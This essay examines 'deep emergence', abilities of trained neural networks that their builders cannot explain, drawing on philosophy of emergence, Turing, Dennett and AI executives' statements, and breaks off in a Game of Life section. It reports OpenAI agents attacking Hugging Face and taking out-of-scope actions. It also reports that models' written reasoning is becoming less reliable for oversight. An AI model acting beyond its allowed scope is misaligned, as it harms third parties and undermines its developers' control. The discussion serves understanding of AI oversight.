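# Deep emergence: capabilities that engineers can build but not explain

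## What deep emergence means, and how it differs from unpredictability and complexity

Emergence occurs when a system of many interacting parts has properties that the parts do not have on their own. For example, water is wet and gold is shiny, but single water molecules and gold atoms are not. G. H. Lewes coined the term in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875), and how to define it is still "a substantive question in itself", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*. Physicist Ross McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, finds no consensus on what emergence is, how to define it or why it matters. McKenzie defines it by novelty, meaning only that the whole has a property its parts lack. On this definition, an emergent system may or may not have the dozen other features that people associate with emergence, such as unpredictability,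 complexity and self-organisation.

Deep emergence covers a narrower class of cases, in which an engineered system can do things that nobody programmed into it and that its builders cannot explain. For example, a large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, but it may also turn out to be able to translate, write working software or add two numbers. Although its engineers can read every number stored in it, they cannot explain how it does most of what it can do.

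"Deep emergence" has no settled definition and does not seem to be an established technical term. It is missing from two classifications of emergence. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* sorts emergence into simple, weak, multiple and strong, while Carroll and Parola's *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) divides it into featureless, local, nonlocal and augmented. The definition used here is therefore a stipulation. A capability is deeply emergent when it belongs to the organised whole and not to any part alone, nobody wrote it into the system, and people with full access to the system's parts, rules and history still cannot say how the system does it.

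In this definition, a capability is something the system does reliably, as a test can show, so one lucky output does not count. "Nobody wrote it in" means that nobody specified the method. Engineers who reward a program for winning at chess have specified the result but not how to achieve it, so the capability can still qualify. The "full access" condition excludes trade secrets and lost recipes, because the makers of a sealed device may understand it fully even if it baffles everyone else.

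To "say how" a capability works is to explain mechanistically which parts do what and how together they produce the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that such explanations of neural networks be causal and falsifiable. However plausible an explanation sounds, researchers must be able to intervene on the parts and find it wrong. "Cannot" means that researchers have made a serious attempt and still can't give such an explanation, so a capability does not qualify merely because nobody has examined it.

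### Weak and strong emergence

The strictest idea of emergence comes from the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes at length, he held that no one could deduce the characteristic properties of an emergent whole, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. Broad still thought that the same parts in the same arrangement always produce the same properties. But he considered the law connecting the arrangement to the properties an additional brute fact about the world, which scientists can learn only by studying wholes of that kind. Philosophers now call this strong emergence.

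The physicist Philip Anderson made a milder claim. In "More Is Different" (1972), he accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that this lets anyone reconstruct the world from them. For example, when you push on one face of a solid, all its atoms move together. Anderson thought this rigidity follows from the basic laws, but that nobody would discover it by studying those laws alone.

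Two later definitions make the milder idea more precise, in different ways. The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed in 1997, in a passage that *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) reproduces, that a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and the external conditions "but only by simulation". The standard example is the patterns of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. David Chalmers drew the distinction differently in an essay published in 2006. As Fromm reports him, a strongly emergent phenomenon cannot be deduced from the low-level laws even in principle, while a weakly emergent one is merely unexpected given those laws. The two philosophers' uses of "weak" differ, although Fromm treats them as equivalent. An unexpected result can still have a half-page derivation that nobody had thought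 of, which makes it weakly emergent for Chalmers but not for Bedau.

Metaphysicians draw the boundary differently. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, calls emergence weak if it is compatible with physicalism, roughly the view that physical facts determine all other facts, and strong if it is not. Jaegwon Kim describes the usual contrast as between an "ontological" conception, about what exists, and an "epistemological" one, about what people know.

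Deep emergence does not require strong emergence, and the engineered cases give no reason to believe in it. Carroll and Parola point out that if large-scale behaviour failed to follow from a small-scale theory, that theory would have to be wrong, or at least incomplete, about the parts when they sit inside the larger system. Their example is electrons in a brain, but the point is easier to see with a program. A language model runs as a long series of multiplications and additions, and anyone with enough patience could carry them out on paper and get the same output. For one of its capabilities to be strongly emergent, some of those calculations would have to give results that differ from the correct arithmetic.

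Every deeply emergent capability of a program follows from the parts and rules, as in weak emergence, but the two concepts differ. Bedau's condition for weak emergence concerns whether any shortcut can replace simulation, while deep emergence concerns whether anyone has an explanation. A system can meet either condition without the other. Someone may understand why a pattern in the Game of Life behaves as it does and still have to run it to learn its state after a million steps. Or a network may do arithmetic by a compact method that researchers have not found yet, in which case simulation was never the only way to derive its answers. Carroll and Parola note that it is hard to say when something is impossible to derive, since "maybe it simply hasn't been derived yet".

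There is one scientific use of the word from which deep emergence differs more sharply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) takes its definition from complexity science, where a higher-level property is emergent if a few "effective" variables can replace the mass of detail underneath. Carroll and Parola give this idea a mathematical form. Let *a* be the detailed state of a system and E_micro the rule that carries it forward in time. Let Φ be a map that turns a detailed state into a coarse one by throwing information away, and E_macro a rule for coarse states. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one when

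Φ(E_micro(*a*)) = E_macro(Φ(*a*)).

One can predict the density and pressure of the air in a room a second from now in two ways. The first is to follow every molecule for that second and then average. The second is to average first and then apply the equations of fluid flow. If both methods give the same answer (in practice, nearly the same), the fluid description has emerged. Emergence in this sense makes explanation easier, because anyone with the averaging map Φ and the fluid equations E_macro can ignore the molecules.

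The builders of a deeply emergent capability know E_micro exactly, because they have the program that runs it. They can also see from tests that the system does something worth describing. But they lack the map and the coarse rule, the vocabulary that would make clear how the system works. *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks* describes a similar idea, conceptual emergence, which occurs when understanding a phenomenon requires a new representation of it. Deep emergence would then be the stage at which people need the new representation but have not found it.

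The philosophical literature is of limited help with artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly sets them aside because their identity depends on human language and practice, which raises separate problems. Tornadoes and ant colonies have no maker, so the question of what a maker knows about the thing made hardly arises for them.

### Foretelling, intricacy and explanation

People often call a system "emergent" when they could not predict its behavior, when it is very complex, or when they cannot explain its behavior afterwards. These are separate properties, and deep emergence depends on the last.

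McKenzie distinguishes three senses of prediction that people conflate when they discuss emergence. Logical prediction means deriving a property from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Historical prediction means that someone announced the property before anyone observed it. Nobody did this for most new states of matter, although theorists knew the laws that the particles obey. Dynamical prediction means forecasting a system's course from its starting state, which fails in chaotic systems because tiny differences at the start grow quickly.

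A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, shows that a system can be unpredictable even when we can explain it fully. When it swings hard, it tumbles in a way that no one can forecast for long. A small error δ₀ in measuring the start grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where *t* is time and λ measures how fast neighbouring motions separate. If the error grows tenfold every second, measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three seconds. But Newton's laws, together with gravity, the masses and the lengths of the rods, account for every swing, and the same equations explain why the forecast breaks down.

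An effect can also be predictable but unexplained. Doctors have given general anaesthetics since the 1840s and can predict very well what a given dose will do, but scientists still argue about how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

A modern airliner is complex but not deeply emergent, because people designed its function and assigned each part a role. It has millions of parts, many of which interact through feedback, and no single person could describe them all. But the parts have drawings, suppliers and stated purposes, and when something fails, investigators can usually trace the fault to a component or a procedure and say what it did. The knowledge is spread over thousands of people and filing systems, but together it explains how the airliner works. Fromm would still call the working of such a machine an intended emergent property, since no single part of it can fly.

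"Complex" means different things to different writers. McKenzie recalls that the journal *Science* ran eight survey articles on complex systems in 1999, and that James Ladyman and colleagues later found that each author tied complexity to a different set of features. Complexity also does not simply increase with size. McKenzie notes that a few quantities, such as density and temperature, describe a liquid at rest, whereas the theory of quarks and gluons inside one proton is far harder to work with. Even if complexity just means having many parts that interact nonlinearly, it describes how a system is made rather than how well anyone understands it. At most, complexity is a reason to expect that understanding a system will take work.

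Whether people can explain a behaviour they have already seen is therefore a separate question, and superconductivity shows that the answer can change even when the behaviour does not. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 that some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. By the late 1920s physicists knew the quantum laws that electrons in a metal obey, but they had no satisfactory account of the effect until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published one in 1957. McKenzie calls this "post-diction" rather than prediction, because the three knew what they had to explain and worked towards it. For about thirty years, physicists knew the rules and had measured the behaviour well, but could not work out the steps between them. Deep emergence describes the same gap in systems that people have built.

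Ranking emergence by predictability leaves out whether anyone can explain how a system works. One of the orderings Fromm suggests runs from intentional emergence, which is predictable, through weak emergence, which is predictable in principle, and multiple emergence, which is "not predictable (or chaotic)", to strong emergence. On that scale, a double pendulum would rank well above an electronic circuit whose output is perfectly regular but whose workings nobody can explain.

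### The design-observation-surprise test

In 1999 Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère, who worked on artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and machines), proposed a test for emergence that applies directly to artefacts and is modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence. *Definability in the Real Universe* (Cooper, 2011) reproduces the test in full. A designer constructs a system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L₁. An observer who knows the design completely watches the system run and describes its overall behaviour in a language L₂. The system shows emergence if the two languages are distinct and it is not obvious to the observer how the interactions described in L₁ cause the behaviour described in L₂, so that the behaviour is surprising.

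For example, Craig Reynolds's program for simulated birds, which he called "boids", makes each bird keep a little distance from its neighbours, match their heading and stay near their centre. That description is L₁, and it contains no word for a flock. Someone watching the screen says that the flock split around a pillar and closed up again behind it, which is L₂. A first-time viewer who had read the program would probably not have predicted this.

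The valuable part of the test is the gap between the two languages, which deep emergence also has. Surprise is a more doubtful criterion because it depends on the observer, and observers differ. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) concludes that "expected" and "unexpected" make sense only if someone is there to judge. Carroll and Parola want to keep surprise and novelty out of their definitions because these are matters of individual judgement. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Cooper also quotes, asked whether a designer's surprise comes from some shortcoming in the analysis of the building blocks "or because of something else", and the test cannot answer that question.

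If people with full access to a system have tried and failed to explain a behaviour, then the link between design and behaviour is not obvious to them. But a link can be non-obvious at first and still be explainable. The boids surprise people by splitting around a pillar and rejoining, yet ten minutes with the three rules is enough to understand why. When a bird turns to avoid the pillar, its neighbours turn with it, and the pull towards the middle brings the two halves back together. Non-obviousness is therefore the weaker condition, and far more systems meet it. Surprise also wears off whether or not anyone finds an explanation. Hardly anyone is now astonished that a language model can translate between French and English, but being used to it doesn't help them explain how the model does it.

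### What engineers write when they make a neural network

Most of the disputed cases today are neural networks. Readers need to know what engineers do write to understand in what sense nobody wrote these networks' capabilities.

A neural network is a large mathematical function assembled from simple units. In a common version each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

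output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The weights *w* and constants *b* are the network's parameters. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning how many units there are, how they are arranged in layers, and which feed into which. In a language model, the architecture also includes a mechanism that lets the processing of one word draw on the words before it. The architecture fixes the form of the calculation but not the values of the parameters, much as "y = mx + c" fixes the form of a line but not its slope or intercept.

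They also choose the training data and the loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, the data is an enormous body of text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the loss on a single token is about 0.7 if the network gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

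Then comes the update rule. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. A standard piece of calculus gives, for every parameter at once, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. The program then shifts each parameter a little in the downhill direction,

new value = old value − η × slope,

where η is a small number that the engineers set. With η at 0.01, a parameter that stands at 0.50 and has a slope of 2 moves to 0.48. The program takes the next batch of text and does the same again, many thousands of times over. Working systems use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same.

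Engineers write the architecture, the loss and the update rule, and they gather the data, but they don't write the parameter values. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and a person reading one per second without a break would need about 5,500 years to read them all. The program contains no rules for verbs, French or carrying digits in addition. Whatever lets the network use grammar or do arithmetic is in the parameter values, and the update rule put it there because it lowered the loss.

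In later stages of training, engineers aim for particular abilities more directly. They may show the model examples of good answers or reward it for solving mathematical problems. Even when they deliberately train for an ability in this way, nobody writes the procedure the model uses.

This case also meets the access condition about as fully as any case could. The builders can copy the network, stop it halfway through a calculation, change one parameter and run it again on the same input as often as they like. Neuroscientists have far less access to a brain.

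### Does training count as design?

If training is simply a way of designing, then it seems to matter little that nobody wrote a capability in by hand. Fromm's account of ordinary machines could support this view. He says engineers debug and change a system until the function of the assembled parts matches the purpose they had in mind. Training automates that cycle of trial and correction, but the engineers still chose the purpose and discarded the runs that went badly, and they would claim credit for a successful product.

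The other view is that training is self-organisation, the formation of order without anyone imposing it from outside. McKenzie illustrates the distinction with two regular arrangements of atoms. In a crystal, the spacing comes from the atoms' own interactions. In an optical lattice, a grid made of laser light, the physicist who set up the lasers decided the spacing. McKenzie adds that the line between inside and outside can depend partly on where one draws the boundary of the system.

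Training has something of both. The loss and the data come from outside, like the lasers, and the update rule compares the whole network's output with a target that people supplied, which doesn't happen in a flock of birds. But if a group of units ends up handling quotation marks, for example, that is because its parameters and all the others changed together, not because an engineer gave it that job. In a second run from different random values, other units might well handle them. In Fromm's designed machine, somebody assigned each part a fixed role. By that criterion a trained network is not a designed machine, even where it does exactly what its makers hoped. An essay in Communications of the ACM (2022) calls such systems "trained (but undesigned)" and describes the study of them as an ersatz natural science, in which researchers observe what the system seems able to do and remove pieces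 to see what changes. It also remarks that civil engineers would not celebrate finding that a bridge did something they had not designed it to do.

It seems sensible to conclude that engineers design the process and often the goal, but nobody designs the mechanism. This is enough for the working definition, and it also shows where the 1999 test fits trained networks badly. The test assumes that the designer has described the local interactions between components, but the designer of a network doesn't specify the strengths of those interactions.

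### The objection that "emergent" only names ignorance

The oldest objection to the language of emergence is that it presents a gap in knowledge as a discovery about the world. In the classic statement of this objection, "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that whether a property of a whole can be deduced from its parts depends on which facts about the parts one may use and which theory one has. A property that can't be deduced under one theory may be deducible under another. They concluded that "emergent" describes a phenomenon's relation to what is known at a given time, not a trait of the phenomenon itself.

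In 1925 Broad offered common salt as a possible case of emergence, though he said he could give no conclusive example. As far as he knew, he wrote, salt's behaviour could not be deduced from the properties of sodium, chlorine or their other compounds. Within a few years, according to Cooper, Paul Dirac (who had once attended Broad's lectures in Bristol) and others had developed the quantum mechanics that explains much of chemistry, and the reputation of Broad's school never quite recovered.

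Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, put the complaint more bluntly in "The Futility of Emergence" (2007). He argued that when people ask why a brain is intelligent and hear that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, they feel that they have learned something. Yet the phenomenon, he wrote, "possesses the same sacred impenetrability it had at the start", a line that *Emergence Spirals* quotes in order to dispute the essay. He suggested deleting the word "emergent" to see whether the sentence loses anything, or replacing it with "magical" to see whether it reads any differently. Critics accused him of attacking a view that nobody held. In *Is Emergence Magic?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter looked for such a view and soon found an interview with Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on emergence, in which the answer to "what exactly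 is emergence?" began "Emergence is something magical". Daria Kim's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems* collects similar language from writing about AI, including descriptions of emergent behaviour as "alchemy" and as a sign that machines are acquiring minds of their own.

This criticism is right when applied to explanations. "The network can add because addition emerged" explains nothing. Specialists can use the word "emergence" without making that mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines emergence as an observation about a series of models, tied to a particular measure and set of test inputs, and states that it does not treat emergence as an explanation.

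"Deeply emergent" is meant to classify a situation, in the way that "undiagnosed" classifies a fever. A doctor who calls a fever undiagnosed hasn't identified its cause, but the word still carries information and changes what the doctor does next. Yudkowsky's deletion check shows what information "deeply emergent" carries. If we delete the label from "this network's ability to add is a deeply emergent capability", we keep the claim that the network can add but lose the claim that nobody wrote the procedure and that people with every parameter in front of them cannot state it. The lost claim can be false, as it is for a pocket calculator, which also adds.

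Hempel and Oppenheim are partly right, since deep emergence is by definition relative to what people know. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, says that emergence in general typically depends on the limits of our knowledge and tools. He adds that emergent behaviour is still not merely subjective, because it can leave measurable signs, such as patterns in how information flows through a system. Similarly, whether anyone has explained a network is a fact about people, but differences between networks are part of why one remains unexplained for years while another is explained in an afternoon.

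If somebody publishes a correct and tested account of how a network adds, the ability stops being deeply emergent, even though the network hasn't changed. Some readers will find this odd, but mathematicians use "unsolved" in the same way without difficulty. Anyone who wants a property that doesn't depend on what people know will have to use complexity, or weak emergence in Bedau's sense, and neither indicates whether the builders know how the network works.

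## The claim that a maker need not understand what it makes

Deep emergence is possible only if people can build something that works without knowing how it works. The best-known early statement of this idea came from Robert Mackenzie Beverley, a critic of Darwin who thought it absurd. In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), he complained that Darwin had made "Absolute Ignorance" the builder of living things. He wrote that the principle of the whole theory was that one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it.

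The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the passage famous in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009). He attributes it to MacKenzie and dates it to 1868, but library records suggest that the author was Beverley and the date 1867. Dennett thought that Beverley had described Darwin's theory vividly and was wrong only to find it ridiculous.

The passage assumes what it needs to prove, that skilful work requires a skilful mind, and it doesn't identify a step in natural selection that fails. But Darwin's theory has no maker, while an engineer is a maker who knows at least something about the job, so the claim about engineers needs its own argument.

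### Turing's ignorant teacher

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how to program a computer to converse well enough to pass for a person. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate, about a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program that could learn, which he called a child machine, and educating it. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

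Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher may be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, programmers try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing was answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, which he attributed to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's mechanical computer in the 1840s. If a teacher doesn't know what is going on inside the machine, it is odd to say that the teacher ordered each step.

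In 1950 this was a forecast with hardly any evidence. Turing had taught one small child machine "a few things", but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

The same paper describes another program, which Turing set up himself on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. Observers could not work out the program because they saw only its replies, whereas the teacher of a learning machine can look inside it and still not know what is going on.

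### How a search can replace understanding

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis (1988) wrote that the idea of emergence appeals to engineers because they could build intelligence "without first understanding it" if it emerged by itself from a large enough network of simple parts. He called this idea seductive but useless as a plan, since builders cannot learn from it how to construct such a system or why it would work.

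Searching for a design is a more practical plan, and it also explains how a maker can succeed without understanding the result:

1. A search needs a way to produce and vary candidates, and a test that separates better candidates from worse ones.
2. An engineer can supply both without knowing a candidate that passes.
3. If the search succeeds, the engineer therefore has a solution without having needed to understand it.

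Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can test each number from 51 upward until reaching 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. This requires knowing how to add and square, but no theory of which numbers have the property. Turing described learning as the same kind of search, for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion".

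Hillis ran a search whose results were harder to understand than the number 81. He evolved programs that sort numbers through a pattern of comparisons and swaps. To sort three numbers, for example, a program could compare the first and second and swap them if they are in the wrong order, do the same with the second and third, and then repeat the first step. A program's chance of survival depended on how accurately and efficiently it sorted. The survivors had offspring that combined their parents' instructions, with an occasional random change. Over tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands of programs evolved to include very efficient ones. Hillis had written the simulation, but he said that he did not understand in detail how the sorting programs had come about or how they worked.

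It is even possible to be certain that such a program works without understanding it. According to a standard theorem, a fixed pattern of comparisons and swaps that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of any numbers. With sixteen numbers there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, lists of zeros and ones, and a computer can try them all in moments. An engineer who has run this check knows that the program never fails, but may have no idea why its swaps come in that order. (This alone would not make Hillis's programs deeply emergent, because he does not report a serious attempt to explain them.)

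The same argument applies to training a neural network, where the candidates are parameter settings and the test is the loss. The program that calculates the slope of the loss doesn't need information about what any parameter is for. A language model's training text contains the right answers, but not a method for working them out.

### What the engineer still has to know

The argument applies only if the search succeeds, and most conceivable searches would fail. Dennett's 2000–2001 address *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* borrows the example of a library of all possible books from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. If each book has 500 pages of 2,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100, the library has 100^1,000,000 volumes. The observable universe has only about 100^40 particles. Someone who drew volumes at random would never find a good play, even with a perfect test for one. Natural selection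 avoids this problem because it keeps small improvements and builds on them.

An engineer must therefore choose candidates and a test that reveal small improvements. A pass-or-fail result gives a search very little information. Turing pointed out that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment cannot receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments. A thousand of them carry at most a thousand bits, about as much as 125 characters of ordinary computer text.

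Some understanding of the solution also helps, even if it isn't strictly necessary. Turing expected his experimenter to be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Hillis admitted that if his simulation had not produced working programs, he would have had very little idea how to repair it.

His other example was a simulation of flowing fluid. It uses particles of equal mass that all move at the same speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the simulation produces whirlpools and turbulence that look just like those of a real fluid. Its builders did not need to know the forces between molecules or solve the equations of flow. But "Absolute Ignorance" would be a poor description of them, because they were physicists who knew a lot about fluids,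 as Hillis stressed. They used this knowledge to work out which features they had to preserve, such as the conservation of energy.

Engineers must understand the test above all, because a search finds whatever passes it. If a test for sorting programs only checks whether the output is in ascending order, a program that ignores its input and prints "1, 2, 3" will pass. Before he had seen any solutions, Hillis ruled this out by allowing his programs only to compare and swap numbers, so every number that went in also came out.

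Success at sorting is easy to define, but good judgement and good conduct are much harder. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says that current training algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He also says that training for good conduct depends heavily on which situations the training covers. His example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but they took other out-of-scope actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. On this account, training had produced behaviour that was good enough for the situations it covered but was not what OpenAI wanted.

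None of this refutes the argument, since the engineer still need not understand the solution. But passing the tests does not guarantee that a system does what its engineers wanted, and this matters most in situations that nobody tested. An explanation of how the system works would help engineers judge them. Without one, they can vouch for the system only in the cases their tests cover, unless they have something like the sorting theorem, which lets a finite set of tests cover every possible case. Pachocki says that AI researchers have no satisfactory theory of how trained models generalise to new situations, and that they are unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI.

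### Who lacks the comprehension?

Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what Darwin and Turing had discovered. In the 2009 paper he set Beverley's sentence beside a second one modelled on it: a perfect computing machine does not need to know what arithmetic is. Before Turing, "computers" were people who did calculations for a living, many of them women with degrees in mathematics. They knew what arithmetic was, but Turing showed in 1936 that they didn't need to, because a calculation can be broken into steps so simple that a machine can carry them out by responding only to the symbol in front of it and its own current state.

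Beverley's sentence is about ignorance in whatever does the making, while Dennett's is about ignorance in the thing made. "Without comprehension" can therefore mean that the makers don't know how the system does what it does, or that the system doesn't understand what it is doing. People who quote the phrase about AI often switch between these meanings, though neither implies the other.

A system can lack comprehension even when its makers don't. A pocket calculator doesn't know what a number is, but its designers understand the calculator completely. Dennett makes a similar comparison between a lobster trap and the sieve that a caddis fly larva builds to catch food from the water. The two look strikingly alike, and both are shaped that way for good reasons. The people who make lobster traps mostly know these reasons and can explain them in a patent application. The larva doesn't know them,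 and neither does natural selection, which has no mind.

Parents show that the implication fails in the other direction too. Their child may come to understand long division, although neither they nor the child's teachers can say how the child's brain does it. Parents don't build a child in the way that engineers build a machine, but Dennett has a thought experiment about a creature that is built. Dr Frankenstein builds Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If Frankenstein had stored the finished text in its memory, he would be the author and the creature would be a fancy word processor. But he might instead have given it invented memories and an urge to write, and let it compose the play itself. He could not then foresee the play or say how each line came about. Dennett uses the case to ask who wrote *Spamlet*, but it also shows that Frankenstein's ignorance doesn't settle whether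 Spakesheare understands the play.

The most famous argument against machine understanding concerns whether a system understands, not whether its makers do. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies. Searle concluded, according to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, that a system may pass Turing's conversational test without any genuine understanding of the language it uses. The people who wrote the rules may still understand them thoroughly. If Searle was wrong and some language models do understand Chinese, their engineers are no closer to knowing how the models do it.

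Someone who quotes the phrase to prove that language models understand nothing is claiming more than Dennett did. He thought that comprehension comes in degrees, and that nature builds it out of parts that have none, just as it builds living cells out of proteins that are not alive. He wrote in 2009 that as a system's competence grows, the claim that it has no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive". In a talk published by Big Think, he said that people wrongly treat comprehension as the source of competence, when it is an effect of having many competences. The phrase appears again in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, where, according to the reader's notes in *Book Summaries*, it is one of twelve "strange inversions".

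For deep emergence only the makers' comprehension matters, so a network can qualify whether or not it understands anything itself.

### How AI developers describe their own position

The people who run AI companies say openly that they are in the position of Turing's teacher. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that their concern is justified. He wrote that nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses one word over another when it summarises a financial document. He credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and he compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and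 provides water, sunlight and a trellis but does not decide where each leaf goes.

Pachocki used almost the same words seventeen months later. He wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" because it comes mostly from repeating a simple optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but its overall working "evades a description we can fully understand". He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

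Researchers do know something about the insides of these models. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature is a combination of the network's units that corresponds to a concept people can recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be 3 per cent at most. Researchers have also traced some chains of features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years such methods could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

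Pachocki puts more weight on reading the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this text, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He says OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become much more capable without writing anything out. The text would still be weaker evidence than a tested mechanism, since a model's report of its own method can be wrong.

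Amodei acknowledges a commercial interest in what he says, since Anthropic hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage with customers who need explanations for decisions. But the chief scientist of a rival company describes the same ignorance, and admitting it hardly helps either company sell its existing products.

Some critics think people generally describe AI in misleading language. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues that misused words distort how people think about the technology, and traces the habit back to what Babbage wrote about his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed in 1837. The article also quotes Lovelace's warning against "exaggerated ideas that might arise as to the powers" of the machine. It criticizes the vocabulary of computing as a whole and does not respond to Amodei or Pachocki.

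Even so, the complaint is partly right about the word "grown", which can obscure how much developers decide. Pachocki's own essay describes how they reward a model for following a written specification or "constitution" and craft training data to encourage good conduct. "Grown" suits the model's internal mechanisms much better than its behaviour, which developers work hard to shape.

The word also encourages readers to draw conclusions about the nature of the system from its maker's ignorance. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki argued that AI is best understood as "something akin to an alien lifeform". His essay's title encourages that reading, but in the essay he argues only that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so nobody should assume by default that it follows human principles. That warning would be sensible even if the system comprehended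 nothing.

Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is harder to defend. Aircraft engineers, for example, chose good propellers from test data without a full theory of how propellers work. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, such as economies, snowflakes, human evolution and cellular automata. Most of these are not technologies, so the list does not contradict him outright. But people make cellular automata and write down every rule they follow.

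## Conway's Game of Life: known rules and unpredictable behaviour

The Game of Life is the best-known cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule and update together in steps. The Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner made it famous in *Scientific American* in 1970. Anyone can learn all its rules in a minute, so missing information about how Life works does not explain why people fail to predict what it will do.

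Each cell on an unlimited square grid is either alive or dead. It has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and they determine its state in the next generation:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

The player chooses which cells are alive at the start and does nothing after that.

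### The glider

One pattern of five living cells, the glider, changes as follows over four generations (# is a living cell):

```
 start       1         2         3         4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

With columns numbered from the left and rows from the top, the living cells at the start are (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3). The cells at (2,1) and (1,3) have one living neighbour each, so they die. The other three have two or three and survive. The dead cells at (1,2) and (2,4) have three living neighbours, so they come alive, while the dead cell at (2,2) has five and stays dead. This gives generation 1, and repeating the count gives each later generation.

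In generation 4 the living cells are (3,2), (4,3), (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). These are the original coordinates with 1 added to each, so the glider has its original shape again, one cell further along the diagonal. The rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so if nothing is in the way, the next four generations must repeat the process. After 4*k* generations, a glider that started with a living cell at (*x*, *y*) has one at (*x* + *k*, *y* + *k*). To find its position after a million generations, we only have to add 250,000 to each coordinate.

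### Why there is no general shortcut

The R pentomino also has five living cells:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

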